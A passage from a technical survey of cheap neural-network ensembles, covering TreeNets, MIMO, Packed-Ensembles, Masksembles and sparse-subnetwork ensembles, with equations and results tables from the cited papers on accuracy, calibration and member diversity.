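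The difference in epistemic uncertainty did not hold on every dataset. Under shift, BatchEnsemble had lower epistemic uncertainty than the deep ensemble on census income data (0.009 against 0.031), but higher on a small breast cancer dataset (0.015 against 0.009) and on speech sounds (0.026 against 0.017). BatchEnsemble had the best NLL on the income and breast cancer data. On the diabetes data, the shift hardly changed any model's uncertainty.

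For the time series, Blørstad and colleagues put BatchEnsemble layers inside a gated recurrent unit, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained on the earlier part of each series and tested on the later part, so any drift over time counted as natural shift. BatchEnsemble had the lowest NLL and forecasting error on both monthly electricity production and daily temperatures, though the deep ensemble's forecasting error was close. The deep ensemble was slightly better calibrated on temperatures.

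These results seem to contradict those for images. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks cause the difference, because reusing each kernel across the whole image may leave BatchEnsemble too little room to create diverse members. They acknowledge that this does not explain the near-identical members on MNIST, where Zamyatin and colleagues used a fully connected network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also obtained diverse members from convolutional networks with random signs, which is further evidence against this explanation. Differences in initialisation fit all three results better, since Blørstad and colleagues used random signs and the MNIST experiment did not.

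## Several outputs from one network: multi-head models, TreeNets and MIMO

BatchEnsemble saves storage, but every member still needs its own forward pass for each prediction. A network with several outputs can produce all its members' predictions in one pass or little more than one, but getting those predictions to differ is difficult when they come from the same layers.

### Several heads on one body

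The simplest design is the naive multi-head model. It keeps one shared body and gives each member only its own final layer, called a head. The body turns an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, and head $m$ applies its own weights $V_m$ to them:

$$p_m(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}\bigl(V_m h(x)\bigr)_y.$$

The heads start from different random weights but train on the same features and labels. If the features stayed fixed, cross-entropy with weight decay would be a strictly convex function of $V_m$, and every head would move towards the same single minimum, whatever its starting weights. In real training the features change, but they change for all the heads at once.

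In *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) found this collapse in practice. The heads of a 28-layer wide ResNet gave nearly identical predictions on CIFAR-10 test images. In a small convolutional network, the heads also ended up in the same loss basin.

Even so, the naive model sometimes scored better than a single model. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it lowered NLL from 2.700 to 2.339, which is 84% of the reduction from a deep ensemble of four. Averaging near-copies can't explain that improvement, but the naive model also trained for 250 epochs, compared with 200 for the single model. The single model was also badly calibrated, so temperature scaling might have removed much of the difference. On corrupted ImageNet images, the naive model's NLL was slightly worse than the single model's.

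*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) encourages the heads to differ by adding the output of a frozen, randomly initialised network to the output of the trainable one. The frozen part differs from head to head, so each trainable head must learn a different correction to reach the same labels. Away from the training data, these corrections may not cancel the differences between the frozen parts, so the heads' predictions can differ.

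### TreeNets and the choice of split point

A TreeNet shares only the early layers and then branches, so each member has its own later layers and head. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) introduced the design because early layers tend to learn simple, generic features that vary little between networks. The shared layers receive gradients from every branch during training and run only once at prediction time.

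If the shared layers take a fraction $s$ of one network's compute, a prediction from $M$ members costs

$$s+M(1-s)$$

times as much as a prediction from one network. With three members, sharing a third of the compute gives a cost of 2.33, and sharing two thirds gives 1.67. A later split is therefore cheaper, but it leaves the members fewer layers in which to become different. Storage often falls by less than compute, because the early layers of a convolutional network usually hold few of its weights.

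Lee and colleagues varied the split point in CaffeNet, a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They trained five branches on ImageNet.

| Convolutional layers shared (Lee and colleagues) | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (deep ensemble) | 59.47 |
| 1 | 59.62 |
| 2 | 59.32 |
| 3 | 58.39 |
| 4 | 57.73 |
| 5 | 55.25 |
| Whole network (single model) | 56.79 |

Sharing one or two layers did no measurable harm. Sharing five layers made the ensemble worse than one ordinary network, although each branch still had three layers of its own. One possible cause is that the gradients of five branches add up in the shared layers, which acts like a higher learning rate there. Averaging the branches' losses instead of adding them avoids this.

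A second architecture, Network in Network, was much less sensitive to the split point. With four branches, accuracy was between 65.47% and 65.69% at all six split points, compared with 64.08% for the deep ensemble and 58.90% for the single model. The individual branches were 2 to 3 points more accurate than independently trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shared layers learn slightly better features because several branches supervise them. The best of these TreeNets had only 7% fewer parameters than the deep ensemble.

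Later results also depend on where the network branches. Havasi and colleagues tested a TreeNet whose three members shared the first two of a wide ResNet's three groups of layers. A prediction took about 1.5 times as long as a single model's. The members differed more than the heads of a naive multi-head model did, but their predictions were still clearly correlated. On clean CIFAR-100, the TreeNet reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the single model and 82.7% for four independent networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the TreeNet and the naive multi-head model both had an NLL of 0.969, compared with 0.810 for the deep ensemble.

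*NeuroTrails* (2025) reports better results with an earlier split. Its TreeNet shared only four of the 12 blocks in the same kind of network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 83.2%, against 83.3% for three independent networks. The result also held for language models with 350 million parameters trained from scratch. Three branches needed 2.27 times the compute of one model and had a perplexity of 21.06, compared with 21.25 for three independent models and 22.80 for one. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so lower is better.)

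The paper's own method uses a sparse TreeNet, which keeps only a fraction of the weights. During training, the method repeatedly removes the smallest weights and adds the same number elsewhere. The table shows how the split point affected three-member models on CIFAR-100 with 80% of the weights removed.

| Separate blocks per member (*NeuroTrails*) | Accuracy, % | Disagreement, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.89 | 2.9 |
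| 4 | 82.85 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 82.71 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 83.81 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 83.47 | 15.3 |
| 12 (nothing shared) | 83.59 | 16.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 83.62 | 15.4 |

The data are too noisy to support the interpretation in *NeuroTrails* that the peak at eight blocks marks an ideal amount of disagreement, beyond which more diversity is harmful. The last four rows span 0.34 points, and in another of the paper's tables the deep ensemble's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.34 across three seeds. The safer reading is that most of the network must be separate for each member, and that sharing the first third barely lowers accuracy.

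On shifted data, the sparse TreeNet did better than a deep ensemble at every severity of ImageNet-C and was 0.92 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. Sparse training and a longer schedule may explain some of that lead. On clean CIFAR-100, the sparse TreeNet was more accurate than the deep ensemble but had a slightly worse NLL (0.681 against 0.663).

### How MIMO works

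MIMO, short for multi-input multi-output, shares every layer except the first and last. Havasi and colleagues got the members to differ by giving the network several unrelated images at once and asking each head about a different one. A training step works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_M,y_M)$ independently from the training set.
2. Stack the images along their colour channels. Three colour images make one input with nine channels.
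3. Pass this input through the network once. Head $m$ produces a probability distribution for the label of image $m$.
4. Add up the heads' cross-entropies, each measured against its own label, add the weight penalty, and update all the weights.

The loss is

$$L_M(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(y_m\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)\right]+R(\theta),$$

where the expectation is over the independent draws and $R$ is the weight penalty. To classify a new image $x'$, the program stacks $M$ copies of it, runs the network once and averages the heads' probabilities:

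$$\bar p(y\mid x')=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_\theta(y_m=y\mid x',\dots,x').$$

The wide ResNet grew from 36.479 to 36.492 million parameters, and its forward pass from 10.559 to 10.561 billion operations. With three members and ten classes, the two extra heads contain almost all the new weights, about 6,400 each. The wider first layer adds fewer than 900.

Drawing the training images independently keeps the members distinct. Image $x_2$ contains no information about label $y_1$, so the best prediction of $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. If head 1 used a feature that varied with $x_2$, that feature would act as noise and raise the loss. Training therefore pushes each head towards features of its own image, and the network needs separate features for each input.

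The first layer has to make this separation possible. Ramé, Sun and Cord (2021), in *MixMo*, point out that a linear layer applied to stacked images is a sum of separate encodings:

$$W\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=W_1x_1+W_2x_2.$$

The later layers receive only this sum. They can separate the two images if $W_1$ and $W_2$ put their outputs in different channels. In a trained network with 16 first-layer filters, each filter had large weights for only one of the two inputs.

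At prediction, the network receives identical copies of one image, a kind of input it was hardly ever trained on, because two independent draws from 50,000 images match with a probability of only 1 in 50,000. This does no harm if each head's output is independent of the other heads' images.

### Evidence that the members separate

To test that independence, Havasi and colleagues measured how much each pre-activation, the value a unit computes before its nonlinearity, depends on each input. For two members and unit $i$, the dependence on the first image is

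$$V_{i,1}=\mathbb E_{x_2}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{x_1}\bigl(a_i(x_1,x_2)\bigr)\bigr].$$

To compute $V_{i,1}$, the dependence of $a_i$ on the first image, one holds $x_2$ fixed, measures how much $a_i$ varies as $x_1$ changes, and averages over many choices of $x_2$. The calculation of $V_{i,2}$, the dependence on the second image, is the same with $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped. A unit used only by the first member has a large $V_{i,1}$ and a $V_{i,2}$ close to zero. Almost all of the wide ResNet's 8,190 pre-activations varied with just one input, with two members and with three.

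On CIFAR-10, the predictions of MIMO's members disagreed about as often as those of independently trained networks, and more often than those of a TreeNet or BatchEnsemble. In a small network with three convolutional layers, the members also ended in separate loss basins. This result is weaker than the same finding for a deep ensemble, because the members share the body of the network and the experimenters could interpolate only the input and output layers.

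These measurements all come from clean CIFAR-10 images and networks trained on fully independent inputs. They explain how MIMO can work but don't show whether its members remain as different on corrupted images.

### The number of members and the repetition probability

Separate members have to divide the network between them, and the cost grows quickly. Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures*, worked out how much each member gets. Suppose a layer has $C$ input and $C$ output channels, and $M$ members each use their own $C/M$ channels on both sides. Each member then has

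$$\left(\frac{C}{M}\right)^2=\frac{C^2}{M^2}$$

of the layer's $C^2$ weights. With two members, each has a quarter of the weights, and the half that would connect one member's channels to the other's does no useful work. With four members, each has only a sixteenth. MIMO therefore resembles an ensemble of narrow networks inside a wide one, in which every member also has to learn its own copy of the generic early features.

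Havasi and colleagues found that individual members of the wide ResNet on CIFAR got steadily worse as $M$ grew, while the ensemble did best with two to four members. Accuracy peaked at a smaller $M$ than log-likelihood did, so a user who cares mainly about the predicted probabilities may want one more member. MIMO was also more sensitive than a single model to strong weight penalties, increasingly so as $M$ grew, so a penalty tuned for one network may be too strong for MIMO.

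A ResNet-50 on ImageNet did not have enough capacity for even two independent members. Havasi and colleagues addressed this with input repetition, setting $x_2$ equal to $x_1$ with probability $\rho$ and drawing it independently otherwise. When the inputs match, both heads can use the same features, so the members can share some of the network.

At $\rho=1$ the inputs are always the same, and the first layer computes

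$$W_1x+W_2x=(W_1+W_2)x.$$

That is an ordinary first layer with one set of weights, so the model becomes a naive multi-head model and its members merge. The best $\rho$ lies between the extremes. Across the values tested, the ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from about 74% to 77%, and Havasi and colleagues chose $\rho=0.6$. A version with twice as many filters varied only between about 78% and 79%, which is consistent with capacity being the limit. At $\rho=0.6$ most training inputs contain the same image twice, so we can't assume that the evidence for separate members on CIFAR applies to this model.

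A third setting, batch repetition, means that MIMO as published takes more compute to train than a single network, though it still needs little storage and little compute to run. Each training batch repeats its examples several times, grouped with different partners each time, which makes the gradients less noisy and gave a slight improvement. On CIFAR, MIMO trained for 250 epochs with four repetitions, equivalent to 1,000 ordinary epochs. The single model trained for 200 epochs, and the four networks of the deep ensemble for 800 in total. On ImageNet, MIMO needed the equivalent of 300 epochs, compared with 90 for one network and 360 for four. *NeuroTrails* lists MIMO's training compute as equal to that of one network, which leaves out these repetitions.

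### Later variants and independent tests

Ramé and colleagues improved the way MIMO combines its inputs. During training, they often paste a rectangular patch of one input's encoding into the other's instead of adding the two. At prediction time, they still add them. With two members on CIFAR-100, this raised the wide ResNet's accuracy from 83.06% to 85.40%. Each head has to classify a partly hidden image, which makes the members stronger and more diverse. Using more than two members did not help in networks of ordinary size.

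Sun and colleagues then tried to make the members share features. Their method, unmixing, reuses the patch's outline near the end of the network so that each head receives only the features from the locations that belong to its own image. Both heads can then use the same feature. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two wide ResNets, two and five times the basic width. The second and third rows also start both input encoders from the same weights.

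| Ensemble / average member, % (Sun and colleagues) | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch mixing, separate members | 74.8 / 71.6 | 81.9 / 79.4 |
| Unmixing throughout | 79.0 / 79.0 | 82.1 / 82.1 |
| Unmixing that fades out by epoch 100 | 79.0 / 76.7 | 82.4 / 81.6 |

With unmixing throughout, the members became identical, yet the narrow network gained more than four points because it performed better as one good network than as two poor ones. Fading the unmixing out gave the members a shared start and then let them diverge, but in the narrow network their average scored no higher than the merged version. The wider network gained 0.3 points.

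*Network Fission Ensembles for Low-Cost Self-Ensembles* (2024) makes the opposite criticism of MIMO, that its members lack diversity because they share most of the network. The members do share most of the architecture, but measurements by Havasi and Sun indicate that they share almost no features after training. When the inputs are independent, weak members are a more likely problem than a lack of diversity.

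MIMO had the same problem in an independent test on a very small network. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, classified synthetic images of five industrial parts with a LeNet-5 convolutional network of 80,865 parameters. MIMO with three members was 96.63% accurate, below the single model's 97.72% and the deep ensemble's 98.53%. Its NLL was about the same as the single model's. Thuy and Benoit tried three and four members but not two, which would have suited such a small network better.

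The evaluation also included ten kinds of parts that were absent from training. On these parts, disagreement between MIMO's members, measured by entropy difference, rose only slightly, while the deep ensemble's rose substantially. MIMO's total uncertainty still rose, because the individual members became less confident. When the system passed its most uncertain cases to a person, MIMO's accuracy on the rest was close to the deep ensemble's. A user could therefore still benefit from MIMO by rejecting inputs with high total uncertainty, but disagreement between members would be a weak signal.

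In *SAE*, Ferianc, Fan and Rodrigues (2024) searched over one to four inputs together with early exits, which are extra heads attached to intermediate layers. They also let the repetition probability change during training. No configuration was best everywhere. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, two inputs gave the best average accuracy and four the best calibration. On retina images, MIMO's NLL was comparable to a deep ensemble's. On blood-cell images, an ordinary network with one input and one exit gave the best calibration. MIMO users will probably need to tune the number of members for each task and metric.

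MIMO is also poorly suited to some kinds of data. Gorishniy and colleagues decided against using it for tabular data because its first layer has to take the concatenated inputs of all the members. With 32 members, 1,000 features and 32 numbers per feature, that layer would have about a million inputs. Individual members are also hard to inspect or remove because they are mixed together in the same weights.

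Some recent work uses MIMO's training without averaging the outputs. In *RevMUX* (2024), for example, a language model processes several different inputs in one pass and returns a separate answer for each. This is meant to increase throughput and provides none of an ensemble's benefit.

### Training members to differ

Since the average prediction is what counts at test time, it seems natural to train on the loss of that average. Lee and colleagues tried this on ensembles of separate networks, and it made them worse. On CIFAR-10, four networks trained on their own losses reached 80.72%. Training on the average of their raw scores gave 79.32%, and training on the average of their probabilities gave 77.10%, no better than the single model's 77.06%. Lee and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the gradients. When the loss depends on an average score $\mu=\frac1M\sum_m z_m$,

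$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_m}=\frac1M\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu},$$

which is the same for every member.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, confirmed the failure of joint training on ImageNet with eight architectures. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy with independent training and 62.74% with joint training. They argue that identical gradients don't fully explain the failure, because jointly trained members whose probabilities are averaged receive different gradients and still do badly.

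Jeffares and colleagues start their explanation by decomposing an ensemble's loss into the members' average loss minus their diversity. Joint training rewards diversity directly, and the members can produce it without learning anything. Suppose the target is 6 and two members both predict 5. The ensemble's squared error is 1 and the diversity is 0. If one member moves to 8 and the other to 2, the average prediction is still 5, so the error stays at 1 while the diversity rises to 9. They call this learner collusion.

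To test for it, they trained on a weighted mixture of the two losses,

$$L^\beta=(1-\beta)\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(f_m,y)+\beta\,\ell(\bar f,y),$$

which is independent training at $\beta=0$ and joint training at $\beta=1$. On four tabular regression tasks, diversity rose sharply as $\beta$ approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's predictions removed around half of that diversity without changing the ensemble's output. Dropping a few members at random also did far more damage than with independent training, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled. On CIFAR, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training and test loss.

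The damage appeared mostly near $\beta=1$, so a small weight on the joint loss may be harmless. MIMO avoids the problem because each head has its own loss, and anyone training a TreeNet should do the same. These experiments used unshifted test data, but they give good reason to distrust diversity measured on the training set.

Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, instead asked for diversity on images that have no right answer. Their Sample Diversity method feeds the members images of uniform random noise and adds a reward for giving different outputs. It scales each member's logits to length one, places them in the columns of a matrix $\tilde Y$ and maximises

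$$\log\det(\tilde Y^\top\tilde Y).$$

For two members whose logits have cosine similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$. The reward is −1.66 at $c=0.9$ and reaches its maximum of 0 when the two vectors are at right angles. The determinant is always zero if there are more members than classes, so larger ensembles need a different measure of distance.

This method was compared with ADP, an earlier method that rewards ensemble members for differing in how they spread probability over the wrong classes for real training images. Each ensemble had five 20-layer ResNets, and the results are averages of three runs.

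| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5: accuracy, % / ECE (Mehrtens and colleagues) | No regulariser | ADP | Sample Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 54.3 / 0.170 | 54.9 / 0.126 | 57.9 / 0.134 |
| TreeNet | 52.3 / 0.234 | 53.5 / 0.180 | 54.5 / 0.213 |
| BatchEnsemble | 51.2 / 0.285 | 51.7 / 0.171 | 54.5 / 0.175 |

Sample Diversity raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.2 to 3.6 points and lowered it on clean images by at most 0.3 points. On the corrupted images, the TreeNet and BatchEnsemble with Sample Diversity matched the deep ensemble without it. But the deep ensemble gained the most accuracy from Sample Diversity, so the other two still trailed it when all three used the method. Calibration, by contrast, improved most for BatchEnsemble, which shares the most weights.

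The ECE figures are less reliable than the accuracy figures because Mehrtens and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each severity using labelled test images, which a user would not have. Even with a fitted temperature, BatchEnsemble without a regulariser had a surprisingly high ECE of 0.097 on clean images.

It is also unclear whether diversity caused the gain. In the TreeNet, Sample Diversity barely raised the entropy of the averaged predictions on corrupted images. When the team replaced the random noise with photographs from TinyImageNet, accuracy at the highest severity fell to 52.0%, about the same as with no regulariser. Several CIFAR-10-C corruptions are kinds of noise, so the networks may have benefited simply from training on noise. Training with the same noise images but without the reward for different outputs would help separate the two explanations.

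## Dividing one network into separate smaller ones

In MIMO, a network separates into members during training, and the weights that would connect one member to another end up having no useful effect. Packed-Ensembles, which Laurent and colleagues introduced in 2022, divide the network before training starts. The method removes the connections between members and uses the parameters this frees to widen each member. The members share no weights, as in a deep ensemble, but each is smaller than the original network.

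### How Packed-Ensembles split a layer

In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel depends on every input channel. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups, and each output channel uses only the inputs in its own group. If every layer keeps the same $M$ groups, the network consists of $M$ separate networks that a processor can run as one. All $M$ networks receive the same images, but their gradients stay separate because no connections link them.

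As in MIMO, splitting alone would leave each member with only $1/M^2$ of the weights. To limit this loss, the method first multiplies the width of the whole network by a factor $\alpha$. It can also split each member's channels into $\gamma$ subgroups, which divides that member's weights by $\gamma$. Take a layer with $C$ input channels, $C'$ output channels and $k\times k$ kernels, which has $CC'k^2$ weights. After the split, each member has $\alpha C/M$ inputs and $\alpha C'/M$ outputs, so the members together have

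$$M\cdot\frac{\alpha C}{M}\cdot\frac{\alpha C'}{M}\cdot\frac{k^2}{\gamma}=\frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}\,CC'k^2$$

weights. The packed layer is therefore $\alpha^2/(M\gamma)$ times the size of the original.

A layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 kernels has 589,824 weights. With $\alpha=2$, $M=4$ and $\gamma=1$, the layer widens to 512 channels and each member gets 128 of them, so each member has 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights. The four members together have 589,824, the same number as the original layer. Increasing $\gamma$ to 2 splits each member into two subgroups of 64 channels and halves the total to 294,912. Setting $\alpha=M$ and $\gamma=1$ makes every member as large as the original network, which gives the architecture of a deep ensemble.

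Actual networks deviate from this ratio. Every member needs all three colour channels and its own output for every class, so the first and last layers grow by a factor of $\alpha$ whatever $M$ is. Laurent and colleagues' exceptions for subgroups have a larger effect on size. They don't use subgroups in the first layer of the network or of a residual block, and they lower $\gamma$ wherever a group would have fewer than 64 channels. With $\alpha=2$, $M=4$ and $\gamma=2$, the formula predicts half the original size. On CIFAR-10, the wide ResNet came to 53% of its original size, ResNet-50 to 62% and ResNet-18 to 73%.

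### Clean CIFAR results and the capacity of the members

The table gives accuracy in percent and then NLL on clean test images, averaged over five runs with four members each. The packed ensembles use $\alpha=2$ and $\gamma=2$, except for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, where $\gamma=1$. The table also includes Masksembles, a related method with overlapping members, for comparison.

| Accuracy, % / NLL (Laurent and colleagues) | Single model | Masksembles | Packed-Ensembles | Deep ensemble |
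|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0 / 0.238 | 94.0 / 0.188 | 94.3 / 0.178 | 95.1 / 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.1 / 0.211 | 95.3 / 0.175 | 95.9 / 0.137 | 96.0 / 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.4 / 0.200 | 94.0 / 0.186 | 96.2 / 0.133 | 95.8 / 0.143 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 1.016 | 74.2 / 1.054 | 76.4 / 0.858 | 78.2 / 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3 / 0.905 | 78.5 / 0.832 | 81.2 / 0.703 | 80.9 / 0.713 |
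| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 80.3 / 0.963 | 74.4 / 0.937 | 83.9 / 0.678 | 82.5 / 0.903 |

With ResNet-50, the packed ensemble matched the deep ensemble on both datasets with about a sixth of its parameters. Its lead of 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 is within the noise, since the deep ensemble's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.43 points across runs. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the packed ensemble's accuracy was only 76.4%, compared with 78.2% for the deep ensemble, and it kept 42% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain over a single network and 73% of its NLL gain. Laurent and colleagues argue that ResNet-18 is too small to divide into four when the task has 100 classes. In the last row, the packed ensemble's lead in NLL is partly due to the deep ensemble's poor calibration.

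Another of their experiments supports the capacity explanation. They removed every source of randomness from training on CIFAR-100, so the four members were identical and the ensemble was only as good as one member. That member reached 77.6% with ResNet-50, 0.7 points below the full-size network, and 71.7% with ResNet-18, 3.4 points below. Once the members differed, averaging raised accuracy to 81.1% with ResNet-50 and 76.3% with ResNet-18. The smaller network gained more from averaging, but its members were not accurate enough for it to match the deep ensemble.

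Separate starting weights alone were enough to make the members differ. The slight randomness of fast GPU arithmetic was also enough, giving 80.9% with ResNet-50 even though the members had the same starting weights and batches. Laurent and colleagues note that this second effect depends on the architecture and numerical precision, so separate starting weights are the safer choice.

Wider members helped up to a point. With four members and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from about 81.1% at $\alpha=2$ to 81.9% at $\alpha=3$, and was between 81.8% and 82.4% at $\alpha=4$. All these scores are above the deep ensemble's 80.9%. Capacity can't explain the difference, because even at $\alpha=4$ each member is no larger than a full network. The difference may be due to noise or to the choice of checkpoint. Laurent and colleagues keep the epoch at which the packed ensemble as a whole scores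 best, but they choose the checkpoint for each member of the deep ensemble separately. Gorishniy and colleagues found a similar advantage on tabular data when they trained separate networks together.

To check whether grouped convolutions alone explain the results, Laurent and colleagues also trained a ResNeXt-50, a single network that uses groups only in the middle layer of each block. It reached 90.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for a packed ensemble of about the same size. But an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 95.1%, so the ResNeXt was probably poorly tuned, which makes it a weak control.

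### Fewer operations do not guarantee more speed

A packed ResNet-50 with $\gamma=2$ needs fewer multiplications than the single model, but it runs more slowly. Laurent and colleagues timed four-member ensembles on one consumer graphics card, in full and 16-bit precision.

| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (Laurent and colleagues) | Single model | Packed-Ensembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per image, billions | 1.30 | 1.00 | 5.19 |
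| Seconds per training epoch, full precision | 37 | 175 | 145 |
| Seconds per training epoch, 16-bit | 22 | 52 | 85 |
| Images per second at prediction, full precision | 3,709 | 1,501 | 1,001 |
| Images per second at prediction, 16-bit | 5,718 | 3,440 | 1,609 |

At full precision, the packed ensemble took longer to train than the deep ensemble, which does five times as much arithmetic, probably because memory traffic slows grouped convolutions more than arithmetic does. With 16-bit numbers, which reduce that traffic, the packed ensemble trained in 61% of the deep ensemble's time. Subgroups made almost no difference to training time, with an epoch taking 51 seconds at $\gamma=1$ and 52 at $\gamma=2$. These timings date from 2022 and depend on both the software and the graphics card, so if speed matters, it is worth timing the packed network on the hardware that will run it.

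### Masksembles: members that partly overlap

Packed-Ensembles assign every channel to exactly one member. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) lets members overlap by an adjustable amount. The method modifies dropout, which switches off a new random set of channels at every training step. Each channel therefore has to work with every other, and Durasov and colleagues argue that this makes the predictions too similar. Masksembles instead draws a few sets of channels to switch off, called masks, before training and keeps them fixed.

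For a layer with $sK$ channels, where the scale $s \ge 1$, the method gives each of the $M$ members a mask that keeps $K$ randomly chosen channels, then deletes any channel that no member uses. (The original paper writes $N$ for the number of masks and $M$ for the number of channels each keeps.) During training, each example passes through one randomly chosen mask. To make a prediction, the method runs the network once with each mask and averages the results.

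Two members have $K/s$ channels in common on average and use about $2K-K/s$ channels between them. Their overlap is therefore

$$\frac{K/s}{2K-K/s}=\frac{1}{2s-1}.$$

The overlap between masks is 1 at scale $s=1$, where all the masks are the same, 1/3 at $s=2$ and 1/5 at $s=3$. When $s$ is very large, the members hardly overlap and behave like separate networks. With very many masks, training uses each one so rarely that the method becomes dropout at a rate of $1-1/s$.

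If the layers keep their original width, a larger scale also makes each member smaller. Durasov and colleagues tested this with four members and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Clean ImageNet (Durasov and colleagues) | Single model | Overlap 0.7 | Overlap 0.3 | Overlap 0.2 | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
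| Training time, hours | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 200 |

Masksembles matched the deep ensemble's calibration but gained little or no accuracy, and accuracy fell as the members became more separate. On corrupted ImageNet images, its calibration was close to the deep ensemble's at scales of 2 and above. The comparison omits a single model with temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the improvement on clean images.

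On CIFAR-10, Durasov and colleagues let the network grow to 2.3 times its original size. Masksembles matched the deep ensemble's 92% accuracy on clean images and was on par with it in accuracy and calibration on corrupted ones. Training took 16 minutes, compared with 40 for the deep ensemble. The single model reached 89%, well below the 94% of Laurent's ResNet-18, so the gains might have been smaller with a better-trained baseline.

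Packed-Ensembles appear to use the same storage better than Masksembles. In a network of fixed size with four masks and a scale of 2, each Masksembles member uses about half the channels and so roughly a quarter of the weights. A packed member with $\alpha=2$, $M=4$ and $\gamma=1$ also has a quarter of the original number of weights, but shares none of them with other members. Laurent and colleagues used these Masksembles settings in the CIFAR tests above, and the packed ensemble was more accurate in all six. Masksembles also needed about five times as many operations per prediction with ResNet-50, because it runs the full network once for each mask.

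### Ensembles of sparse subnetworks

Members can also keep the full width of the network and give up most of its individual connections. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Ensembling with No Overhead for either Training or Testing*, built such members with dynamic sparse training, the technique behind the sparse TreeNet in *NeuroTrails*. It never trains the full network:

1. Choose a sparsity, such as 80%, and start with a random 20% of the weights active. Larger layers keep a smaller fraction.
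2. Train the active weights for 1,000 updates on CIFAR or 4,000 on ImageNet.
3. Remove the half of the active weights that are closest to zero. Activate the same number of inactive ones, choosing those with the largest gradients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that training adjusts both the weights and the pattern of connections.

Liu and colleagues tested one ensemble that repeats the whole procedure from different random starts and another that collects all its members in a single run, much like a snapshot ensemble. The single run first explores connection patterns at a learning rate of 0.1, then refines one member at a time at 0.01 and 0.001. After saving a member, it replaces 80% of the active connections and returns to a rate of 0.01, which is meant to push the network into another basin. With three members on CIFAR, the independent runs took 1.01 times the training compute of one dense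 network, and the single run took 0.61 times.

The next table gives accuracy (%), NLL and ECE on corrupted images. The sparse ensembles have 80% of their weights removed. On CIFAR they have three members. On ImageNet the single run produced four members and the independent runs produced two. The dense ensembles have four members throughout.

| Accuracy, % / NLL / ECE (Liu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
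|---|---|---|---|
| Single dense model | 76.1 / 1.050 / 0.153 | 51.4 / 2.700 / 0.239 | 40.5 / 3.200 / 0.105 |
| Sparse members, single run | 77.9 / 0.814 / 0.093 | 54.0 / 2.156 / 0.137 | 42.6 / 2.987 / 0.058 |
| Sparse members, independent runs | 78.8 / 0.766 / 0.075 | 55.0 / 2.109 / 0.104 | 43.7 / 2.910 / 0.057 |
| Dense deep ensemble | 77.9 / 0.810 / 0.087 | 54.1 / 2.270 / 0.138 | 42.1 / 2.990 / 0.051 |

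The single run achieved at least 98% of the deep ensemble's NLL gain on every dataset, and the independent runs achieved more than 100%. However, Liu and colleagues took the dense scores from Havasi and colleagues instead of training those networks themselves, so the training setup may account for part of the difference. On clean CIFAR-100, the independent sparse networks reached 83.3% accuracy, which was higher than the score taken from Havasi and colleagues for four dense networks but only equal to that of the three dense networks in *NeuroTrails*.

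The scores also don't include temperature scaling. On clean ImageNet images, the independent sparse networks had an ECE of 0.060, worse than the single model's 0.039 and the deep ensemble's 0.031. If they were underconfident there, that would help their calibration on corrupted images, where ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. Their accuracy gains on ImageNet-C don't depend on calibration.

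Changing the connections made the members more varied. On CIFAR-100, members from a single run disagreed on 12.6% of test images when the connections changed and 8.1% when they stayed fixed. Independent sparse networks disagreed on 16.6%, and independent dense ones on 14.5%. Members from a single run still varied less than independent networks, even though most of the connections changed between members.

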